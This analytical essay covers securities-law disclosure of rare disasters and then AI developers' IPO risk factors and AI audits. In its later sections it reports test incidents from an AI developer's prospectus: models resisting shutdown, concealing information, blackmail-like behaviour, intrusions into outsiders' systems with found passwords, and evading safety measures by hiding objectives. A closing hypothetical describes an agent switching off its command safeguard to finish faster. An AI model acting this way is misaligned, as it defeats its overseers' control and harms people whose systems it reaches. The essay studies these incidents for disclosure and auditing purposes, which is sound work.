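In early 2018, Google's staff discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. They found no evidence of misuse, but Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so they could not rule out earlier misuse. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators and invite comparisons with a privacy scandal at Facebook. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that privacy failures could damage its business, and its next two quarterly reports stated no material changes to its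 risk factors. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October.

The Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Alphabet in 2021. The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023) summarizes the ruling as letting investors challenge a company's warning that a risk "could" occur if they plausibly allege that it had already occurred. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. It was closer to the valve company's position than Matrixx was, because the bug had no known victims and Google had fixed it before the reports came out. The case therefore gives some support to treating a near miss as material, at least when the company's own staff expect serious trouble if it becomes public.

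Facebook's shareholders brought a similar case. According to their complaint, as the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) recounts it, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from tens of millions of Facebook users to support Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook privately asked the firm to delete the data, and the firm said it had. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook described misuse of data by third parties as something that could happen. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data, and Facebook's shares fell by about 18%, losing roughly $100 billion in value.

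In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that shareholders had adequately alleged that Facebook's warnings about the misuse of user data were false. The court dismissed their challenge to the warnings about security breaches because they did not allege that any such breach had occurred when Facebook filed its annual report. Facebook had separately paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over how it described the risk of misuse.

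Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. According to the Federalist Society, one question was whether a risk disclosure is misleading if it omits that the risk has materialized in the past. Facebook argued that companies should not have to mention a past event that poses no known threat to the business. The Justice Department supported the shareholders, arguing that a risk disclosure can falsely imply that the danger has not yet materialized. The Court heard argument in November 2024, then dismissed the case without deciding it. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force but did not endorse it. In February 2026 the suit was still in the trial court, where a judge had dismissed part of it.

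The Ninth Circuit extended its rule that month in a suit against Funko, a toy company. Funko had warned that it "must avoid accumulating excess inventory", but shareholders alleged that unsellable toys were already piling up in spring 2022, according to Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Finding Rare Circumstances Where Core Operations Doctrine Applies* (2026). The trial judge had treated the warning as a forward-looking statement under the 1995 safe harbor. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that such a warning "implicitly serves as a comment on the present state of affairs", in a passage of the opinion quoted by the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi. The court rejected a similar claim about delays because none had occurred when Funko warned of them, as A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Partially Revives Putative Class Action* explains.

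The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) criticized the decision for treating warnings about the future as statements about the present. That description is fair, but ordinary readers treat warnings the same way. Someone who hears that a bridge "could" develop cracks will normally assume that it has none yet. The SEC is currently unlikely to make such cases a priority, but private suits continue to succeed, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

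Other appeals courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a fast-food company had warned of possible food-safety problems after tests had found drug residues in some of its suppliers' chicken. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, reasoning that risk factors concern the future and are not meant to inform investors of current harms. That decision does not bind later courts. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a maker of spinal implants had warned that losing a distributor could hurt its sales, without mentioning that it had just lost one. The Third Circuit found that the warning was not misleading, because the risk it described was lower sales and the shareholders had not shown that sales were already suffering.

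Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "the risk." If the valve company warns that its software "could" misreport a valve, the Ninth Circuit would probably say that the risk has materialized, because the software has already done so twice. The Third Circuit might ask whether the business had suffered, and $40,000 of site visits would hardly count as harm. Both courts might accept a warning that a plant "could" explode, since none has. A company could therefore try to protect itself by warning of the disaster and leaving out the near misses. The warning would be true, but investors would lack the most useful evidence of how likely the disaster is. The valve company could avoid this problem by also reporting the two false readings.

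### "We believe the risk is low"

Companies often give an opinion about a danger without describing the evidence. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when such an opinion misleads investors. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from some of those manufacturers. Investors sued under Section 11, arguing that the opinion was false whether or not Omnicare had believed it.

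Justice Kagan's opinion rejected that argument. An honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But she explained that a company can still be liable for an opinion in any of these situations:

- It does not really hold the opinion.
- The opinion contains a false fact. For example, a company might say that it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology, when it does not use that technology.
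- It leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

The last of these is the most useful for rare dangers. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful when it hasn't consulted a lawyer, or when its lawyers have told it the opposite. The Supreme Court repeated in *Macquarie*, quoting *Omnicare*, that "literal accuracy is not enough". Investors expect an opinion in a formal document to rest on a serious inquiry. They also know that experts disagree, so a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

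Suppose the valve company writes, "We believe the risk of a serious accident is low." Investors would have to judge that sentence by what the company did before writing it. Neither an explosion nor ten years without one would prove whether the opinion was true, because a 1-in-200 event is unlikely but possible. The sentence would probably be misleading if nobody had analyzed the false readings, or if the safety team had reported that the risk was too high. It probably would not be if ten engineers had studied the fault and one disagreed with the others.

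The word "low" is also ambiguous. A safety engineer might call a 1-in-200 annual chance of killing hundreds of people intolerable, while a manager used to ordinary business risks might honestly call it low. *Omnicare* gives investors little help here unless the company knew that its readers would understand the word differently. A company could avoid much of this misunderstanding by giving its estimate, or at least the number of failures and trials behind it.

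Appeals courts have also applied *Omnicare* to Rule 10b-5, sometimes in ways that favor companies. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug maker had expressed optimism that the FDA would approve a multiple sclerosis treatment, but had not mentioned that the agency had repeatedly raised concerns about its trial design. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, reasoning that sophisticated investors know that drug companies and the FDA have such discussions. By analogy, an AI developer might not have to disclose every objection from its safety staff, though its defense would be weaker if those staff had concluded that the opinion it stated publicly was wrong.

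### Safety talk that is too vague to count

Courts dismiss many claims over safety statements without deciding whether the statements are true. They treat phrases such as "safety is our first priority" as puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The trial judge in the Funko case had called some of the executives' statements puffery, according to The D&O Diary's *9th Circ. Revives Securities Suit Against Consumer Products Company* (2026).

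One way to tell the difference is to ask what evidence would show that the statement was false. Two log entries disprove "Our software has never misreported a valve," while almost any accident record is compatible with "We are committed to safety." Statements in between depend on context. A judge would probably call "tests rigorously" puffery in the valve company's advertisement, but the same phrase could matter more in a reply to an analyst who had asked about a particular fault.

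A vague statement that survives this test may still not support a class action. In *Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. A general assurance about integrity is less likely to have kept the price up than a specific claim, even if alarming news later contradicts it.

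The puffery rule is sensible, since investors could otherwise sue over nearly every slogan after an accident. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that publishes its failure rate can be liable if the figure is wrong, while one that talks only about its values takes little risk.

### Four disasters

The hardest cases under these rules have followed industrial disasters. In each case below, shareholders or the SEC accused the company of misleading investors about a danger or its consequences.

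| Company and disaster | Date | Deaths | Main payments over disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy, Upper Big Branch mine | April 2010 | 29 | $265 million to shareholders |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon | April 2010 | 11 | $525 million to the SEC and $175 million to shareholders |
| Boeing, two 737 MAX crashes | October 2018 and March 2019 | 346 | $200 million to the SEC |
| Vale, Brumadinho dam | January 2019 | 270 | $55.9 million to the SEC |

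Federal inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders at Massey's West Virginia coal mine in 2009. After an explosion there, investigators found that staff had recorded some hazards in an internal production book but left them out of the official book that inspectors read. Massey had meanwhile told investors that safety came first and published a falling rate of lost-time injuries, which shareholders alleged was understated. A judge refused to dismiss their suit in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled.

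Massey could argue that the citations were public and already part of the total mix. That argument was weak against the claims about the injury rate, because investors could not check the company's internal records. Prosecutors also charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, partly over statements after the explosion that the company did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

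BP's payments were for statements it made after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. It told investors that the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day, when its internal estimates were as high as 146,000. The statements concerned the size of a disaster already under way, so nobody had to weigh a remote probability.

The claims about BP's earlier statements are more relevant to rare dangers. After a refinery explosion killed 15 people in 2005, BP promised a new system for managing safety across its operations. Shareholders alleged that the system did not cover rigs that BP hired from contractors, including the Deepwater Horizon. If so, BP told a half-truth about a specific safeguard. But as described earlier, these shareholders could not sue as a class for the full fall in the share price. The $175 million went to people who bought shares after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

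The SEC's case against Boeing concerned a statement the company made between two crashes of the 737 MAX. After the first crash, according to the SEC, an internal review found that the plane's flight-control software posed an ongoing safety issue and needed fixing. Boeing nevertheless issued a statement in November 2018 calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second plane crashed less than four months later. Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and Muilenburg paid $1 million. The SEC relied on provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive investors.

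This case is unusual because the danger was estimated between the two crashes. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration calculated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, or one every three years. Although a crash on any one flight was very unlikely, another crash somewhere in the fleet was close to certain if nothing changed. The public learned of the estimate only a year later. Because the estimate was the regulator's, it is weak evidence of what Boeing's executives believed.

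Vale's dam is the best test of a remote danger because the company had quantified it. In February 2019, Reuters reported that an internal document from October 2018 put the dam's chance of failing at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the maximum allowed under Vale's guidelines. Vale had estimated that a collapse could cost $1.5 billion and kill more than 100 people. The expected loss was therefore about $300,000 a year, at a company that earned nearly $7 billion in 2018. Even based on the roughly $7 billion in reparations that Vale later agreed to pay, the expected loss would have been only $1.4 million a year.

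Vale could have called the dam immaterial on that arithmetic. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates, while telling investors that auditors had certified all the dams they examined as stable. That case did not depend on the expected loss. In one 2018 analysis, consultants calculated that the dam's safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, was 1.09. Engineers had recommended at least 1.3, and a dam slides at 1. An investor could reasonably care about a false certificate for one dam because it cast doubt on the certificates for the others. Vale settled with the SEC in 2023.

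Each of these companies had reassured investors about a specific matter, such as an injury rate, an oil leak, an aircraft or a set of certificates, while its own records allegedly showed something worse. None paid simply for keeping quiet about a remote danger, so the cases support the half-truth rule much more than any general duty to disclose unlikely disasters. The cases also settled, so no court finally decided what was material, and the sums reflect the risk of losing at trial as well as the strength of the evidence.

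### Judging the danger afterwards

All four cases arose after people had died, and knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

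Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias in a legal setting. They asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and told them it should if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of those who judged the risk in advance thought the precaution was necessary. Among other participants, who read the same evidence but also learned that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning about the bias made little difference.

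Some change of mind after a disaster is rational. The investor described earlier thought annual chances of 1 in 20, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 were equally plausible, for an average of 1.85%. If the disaster happens within a year, the probability that 1 in 20 was right rises to about 90%, and the average rises to 4.5%. The investor should now think that similar products are more dangerous. But the company did not have this evidence when it wrote its prospectus, so a jury should judge the prospectus by the 1.85% estimate.

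Courts have long been wary of what Judge Friendly, in a 1978 case, called "fraud by hindsight." Under the 1995 statute, investors suing for fraud must identify the misleading statements and explain why they were misleading at the time. Judges often dismiss suits whose main evidence is that something later went wrong. This protects honest companies from blame for bad luck, but it does little to correct jurors' hindsight bias once a case gets past dismissal.

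Documents from before the disaster are a better safeguard. Vale's 1-in-5,000 estimate and Google's memo show how insiders saw the danger before anyone knew the outcome, so a jury doesn't have to rely on later recollections. Such records can also help a defendant if they show that it investigated carefully and had good reason to think the danger was small.

Hindsight can also make a danger look smaller than it was. A dam with a 1-in-5,000 chance of collapsing each year has a 99.6% chance of standing for 20 years. If it does, people may wrongly conclude that the engineers who worried about it were mistaken.

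## What AI developers tell investors about catastrophe

Massey, BP, Boeing and Vale answered for their statements to investors only after people had died, but the AI developer Anthropic described a possible catastrophe before it sold any shares to the public. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement on June 1, 2026, published its prospectus on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

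Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of this section with the same section in other technology companies' filings. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, Quantinuum's has 50,400 and Meta's has 15,600. Reading Anthropic's at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

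Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies initial public offerings (IPOs), told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The number of risks Quantinuum disclosed supports his point. The company builds quantum computers, which few people expect to threaten humanity, so the length of a company's risk list is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is.

### One sentence about humanity

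Much of the press coverage concerned one 61-word sentence. In it, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers failed to use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic said the concern applied particularly if people misused or weaponized such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

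The sentence reports other people's concerns, so it is true as long as somebody has raised them. It does not include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or specify which safeguards would be enough. A shareholder would have little basis for challenging it in court, but it would also be of little use in valuing the shares. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), objecting that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

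The objection has some force, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more specific elsewhere. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If an ordinary danger had the same chance of wiping out one company, the expected loss on an $83 share would be $8.30 to $20.75, and the company could hardly call the danger immaterial.

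But a test about buying and selling is poorly suited to extinction, because investors can't avoid that loss by choosing a different stock. If AI killed everyone, a person who had bought a share for $83 would be no worse off than one who had left the money in a bank. The risk of extinction is therefore nearly irrelevant to the choice between stocks, and the risk of a smaller catastrophe matters more. If a Claude model helped someone kill 5,000 people, Anthropic could face ruinous claims and lose its customers while most other companies carried on as before.

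Shareholders might still care about extinction when they vote, as the *TSC* wording allows, but at Anthropic their votes may have little effect. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned its governance structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

The warning about insurance is more useful to an investor. Nolan reports that Anthropic wrote that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for handling dangerous models, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

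Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, or about $212 billion with the offering's proceeds. Uninsured claims of $300 billion would exceed that by almost $90 billion. Anthropic could sell more shares to raise the difference, but investors might not want them after a disaster. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Since shareholders have limited liability, the victims would bear any losses the company could not pay for.

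### What the models had already done

Anthropic also reported that in testing, its models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and "behavior resembling blackmail", according to Direct Message News, which quotes the filing. It also reported that four models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, Mills writes, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

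Anthropic reported the intrusions as past events and so avoided the trouble Alphabet got into with its hypothetical warnings. The intrusions are also much better evidence of danger than the sentence about humanity, just as the valve company's two false readings are better evidence than a warning that software can fail. The intrusions occurred during Anthropic's own tests and reached outsiders who had no part in them.

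Still, an investor can't estimate how often this happens from a count of four models without knowing how many evaluations the company ran. The reassurance about the models' goals, like Google's about its users' data, is only as reliable as the investigation behind it.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst had advised investors to look in the filing for "material AI-safety incidents", partly because safety is central to Anthropic's brand. The Second Circuit similarly considered the importance of Blackstone's flagship business when judging materiality. A breach that would do little harm to a less safety-minded developer might drive away customers who chose Anthropic for its caution.

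Some passages in Nolan's account combine a present fact with a forecast. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how closely they behave as intended, "may decline as a result". It also wrote that its models increasingly perform its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. These problems resemble a control fault in an audit. Investors have reason to care that a check is becoming less reliable, even if it has not yet missed anything important.

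### How much investors already knew

Most of these subjects were public before October 26:

| Subject | How Anthropic described it | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or existential risk | Possible | A 2023 statement that Amodei signed, and press reports on a draft in September 2026 |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Possible | Anthropic's test results, in February 2026 |
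| Resistance to shutdown, behavior like blackmail | Seen in testing | Earlier coverage of the models' behavior |
| Access to outsiders' systems | Happened during evaluations | News of AI hacking incidents, in July 2026 |

Reuters had obtained an early version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the end of September. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* called the risks in the prospectus "now well-documented". The New Indian Express's *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* (2026) reported the prospectus's wording about existential risks and its warning about "self-preserving behaviour".

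The prospectus adds little about weapons to what Anthropic published in February. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that two Claude models had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" in certain tests. The company called the overall risk from its models' own actions low but not negligible. It is less clear how much the prospectus adds about the intrusions. In July, Common Dreams reported that a security executive predicted more incidents like the Anthropic and OpenAI hacks, so investors knew that such incidents occurred, though not necessarily every detail that Anthropic later gave.

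Other documents in the total mix change how the conditional sentence reads. In the third version of its scaling policy, Anthropic explained that the overall danger depends on several companies, so it had moved away from a commitment to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. An investor who knows this will realize that Anthropic can't ensure "appropriate safeguards" across the industry by itself. Six days before the prospectus came out, METR, an outside evaluation group, published a review of Anthropic's risk assessment.

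On a strict reading of the total-mix test, Anthropic could have left out the blackmail tests without misleading anyone who followed the news. But a retired teacher buying a few shares may never have heard of them, and the Third Circuit has accepted that public information can still move a price when someone presents it more credibly, as a signed filing may do. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that Anthropic had given up unusually little by discussing existential risk for five years, because the warnings were part of its brand. But officers and directors have to sign a registration statement, and Section 11 makes them answerable for what it says.

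Legal caution can also keep information out, and it may be why the sentence about humanity doesn't include Amodei's odds.

### Why disclose so much?

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning". The best evidence for this is that some of the admissions are unflattering. Anthropic wrote, for example, that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company that wanted only to reassure buyers would have had little reason to volunteer this. The Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave a more flattering account of the offering's purpose, describing it as a step toward mitigating AI's risks.

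A more cynical explanation is that companies include warnings as inexpensive protection against shareholder lawsuits. Section 11 limits damages to the offering price, so if a material omission made the shares worthless, buyers could in theory claim up to $81.3 billion. A paragraph with a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing that claim would be worth about $8 million. A sensible lawyer would therefore include almost every risk, so a risk's inclusion doesn't show that the company considers it important.

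This explanation is incomplete, though, because the same paragraph can hurt the company in other lawsuits. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). After a disaster, the victims' lawyers could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic had foreseen it.

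Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects for a different reason. He argues that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with Oxfam. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the erosion of workers' skills.

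He proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its charter requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, and Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. A separate document would not lengthen the prospectus, which answers the usual worry about giving investors too much to read. His register is less useful for rare disasters. Among his examples are a person whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a doctor who lost skills by relying on software. These are real harms, but a company can study them from past cases.

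Other critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Three weeks before the prospectus came out, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). The safety campaigner Max Tegmark made nearly the opposite charge, that AI leaders warn the public about self-improving systems but privately boast to investors that building them is a competitive advantage.

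Tegmark's charge of inconsistency has some merit. In June, Anthropic warned that AI could soon build itself and urged a global pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Yet Mowshowitz describes self-improvement as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing, where the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. The charge of secrecy is weaker, because investors could read about the plan in the prospectus before they bought.

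A similar tension between Amodei's public remarks and Anthropic's filing could matter more in court. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Amodei said Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to outside evaluators but making any broader slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. A judge might dismiss Amodei's remark as puffery, but that would be harder if Anthropic later released a model that its own safety staff had said was not ready.

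### Questions from Congress and the SEC

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on October 27 and asked for answers by November 3. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, summarizes her questions. Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' capabilities and how going public would affect the risks. She also asked for details of spending commitments the company can't cancel and how much revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

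Warren wanted the risks examined more closely before ordinary investors' money was exposed to them, according to Direct Message News. The day before trading began, she complained that Anthropic had not answered for the threats to Americans' retirement savings and the financial system. Other critics also called the IPO a systemic risk, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026).

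Warren's concern extends beyond buyers of Anthropic's stock to retirement savers, who could lose money on other companies if Anthropic's failure spread through the market. It is unclear whether the materiality test counts such losses. The letter is therefore a better argument for financial regulation than for the claim that Anthropic's prospectus left something out.

Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on the same day. They asked for every known incident in which a model had escaped control or its safeguards had been bypassed, and for notice of new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 hours if critical infrastructure was involved. The request is better suited to near misses than a prospectus is, because a company answering it would not have to decide whether an incident was material to investors. But it was only a request,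 and 杨 notes that it created no new legal rule.

According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency's lawyers are looking for two kinds of fraud involving AI. One is the use of AI to dupe people on social media, and the other is companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly. A firm that exaggerates how much AI it uses would fit the second description. An AI developer that understates a 1-in-200 chance of disaster might break the same antifraud rules, but the enforcement chief's remarks do not suggest that the agency is looking for such cases.

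### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June. Warren had asked the SEC to delay that offering too, citing a questionable valuation, a flawed governance structure and changes to index funds (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO*, 2026). The index changes could force passive investors to buy the shares (Quartz, 2026). Warren criticized the SEC for letting the offering proceed (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on SpaceX IPO*, 2026).

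Warren's main complaints about SpaceX were financial, while those about Anthropic began with the company's own words about humanity. Similarly, in the letters that Acito and colleagues studied, the SEC was more likely to challenge companies that had conceded a point against themselves. Two letters from one senator are weak evidence of a pattern, and Warren objected to both offerings. Still, an AI company planning its own IPO might conclude that a blunt warning attracts questions that a vague one would not.

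One company's filing can also reveal facts about another. SpaceX's filing disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so investors learned of it months before Anthropic published anything. If a developer says little about its own incidents, a customer or supplier may have to describe them.

According to Newsday, OpenAI had not reported filing for an IPO when Anthropic submitted its draft in June, although a $122 billion fundraising round had valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Rule 10b-5 covers what a private company tells its investors, but without a registration statement there is no Section 11 claim and no prospectus for outsiders to read. Senator Elizabeth Warren had to write to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in January to ask about its spending commitments and any plans to seek government help, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI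 CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). The public therefore has the least formal disclosure from a developer so large that its failure would affect many people who own no shares in it.

### What the filing and the sale can prove

Anthropic's decision to include a danger in its prospectus does not establish that the danger is material. Item 105 calls for material factors, but companies have strong reasons to include factors that may not be material, and a judge would not have to accept their choice. The SEC reviews prospectuses but does not certify that each listed risk is material.

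The filing is stronger evidence of what Anthropic and its investors knew. After a catastrophe, Anthropic could not plausibly claim that nobody there had considered the possibility, and people who bought shares at $83 would struggle to argue that the company had hidden it from them. They could still sue over a specific omission that made the warnings misleading, such as a failure to disclose an intrusion much worse than the ones Anthropic described.

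Investors may have taken the danger into account even though the sale succeeded. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 17% above the offering price. Investors might have reached that price without considering catastrophe, or they might have valued the shares at $108 if all went well and allowed for a 10% chance of losing everything, which also comes to about $97.

The Third Circuit's price test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the warnings were public before the shares had a stock-market price. The test would be more informative if Anthropic disclosed a new incident now that its shares are trading.

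## Grading a rare catastrophic failure in an AI audit

Investors usually learn of an AI developer's near misses only when the company publishes them. An auditor with access to the developer's test records might find them much sooner, and would then have to report how serious they were. Financial auditors use materiality to judge seriousness. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, and they can't simply adopt a test based on what matters to investors, because an AI audit has different readers and nobody has settled what should happen after a bad grade.

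### Two disabled safeguards

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that maintains other companies' computer systems. A separate program, the safeguard, blocks dangerous commands, such as those that delete backups. An auditor finds that the agent switched off the safeguard in 2 of 40,000 test runs, apparently to finish its task sooner. The agent's predecessor never did this in 40,000 runs of the same tests. The tests used copies of real systems, so nobody was harmed. The developer plans 10 million runs a month.

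Two failures in 40,000 runs is 1 in 20,000, so the best single estimate for 10 million runs a month is 500 disabled safeguards. The 95% range is about 60 to 1,800 a month, provided that the test runs are independent and resemble real ones. Those limits correspond to averages of 0.24 and 7.2 failures per 40,000 runs. An average of 0.24 would produce two or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 7.2 would produce two or fewer also 2.5% of the time.

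The difference between the new model and its predecessor is far from statistically significant. If both models were equally prone to this failure, each of the two failures would be equally likely to turn up in either set of runs, and both would land in the new model's set a quarter of the time. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which both land in the predecessor's set, so the p-value is 0.5. To reach significance at the usual 5% level, the new model would need six failures against none, which would mean 1,500 a month. By the rule of three, the predecessor's zero failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 750 a month. The auditor therefore knows that the new model sometimes switches off its safeguard, but can't tell whether it does so more often than its predecessor.

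### Five grades for the same finding

| Method | What the auditor considers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% cutoff | Failures in 0.005% of runs | Immaterial |
| Significance test | A p-value of 0.5 | Immaterial |
| Probability and magnitude | 500 failures a month and what they could cause | Material if they could cause a disaster |
| Source, content and context | Logs, the agent's behavior, planned use | Probably material |
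| Material-weakness test | Whether controls would stop a serious error | Depends on the error |

The first two grades are low because neither method uses the size of the possible harm or the number of planned runs. If the developer planned 1,000 runs a month instead of 10 million, the agent would disable its safeguard about once every 20 months, but both grades would stay the same.

As in *Ganino*, the percentage also depends on a denominator that the company can often choose. If only 200 of the 40,000 runs gave the agent any reason to disable the safeguard, the failure rate in those runs was 1%. Anthropic's search for the intrusions it later described in its prospectus had the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its model Claude might have had internet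 access, and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. It then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which contained four incidents, or 1 in 120 million, and as far as the company could tell, this scan missed nothing comparable. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models and tasks differed, so the denominators don't explain the whole gap between these rates.

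The significance test fails for another reason. It tests whether the new model is worse than the old one, but a customer mainly needs to know how often the new one will fail. If the new model's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000 and the old model never fails, the auditor would need about 160,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of a significant result. Customers would run the new model that many times in half a day, and it would disable a safeguard in about eight of those runs.

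Weighing probability against magnitude requires an estimate of how often a disabled safeguard leads to disaster, which the tests did not measure. Suppose one disabled safeguard in a million leads to a disaster costing $10 billion, such as the loss of a payment network's records. At 6,000 disabled safeguards a year, the annual chance of disaster is 0.6% and the expected harm is $60 million. Across the 95% range for the failure rate, the expected harm runs from about $7 million to $220 million. But the one in a million is a guess, and the expected harm would be $600 million at 1 in 100,000 or $6 million at 1 in 10 million. The auditor would probably learn more by studying what the agent does once the safeguard is off than by counting more failures.

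Under the *Matrixx* inquiry, the source is good because the logs recorded the failures automatically. As for content, the finding is invalid if a bug in the test program made the safeguard look disabled. The auditor can also rerun the two tasks 1,000 times each. If the agent disables the safeguard in 30 of those runs, it has a stable tendency to do so in certain situations, leaving uncertain only how often customers' tasks resemble those situations. The context is that the agent runs 10 million times a month on systems that customers depend on.

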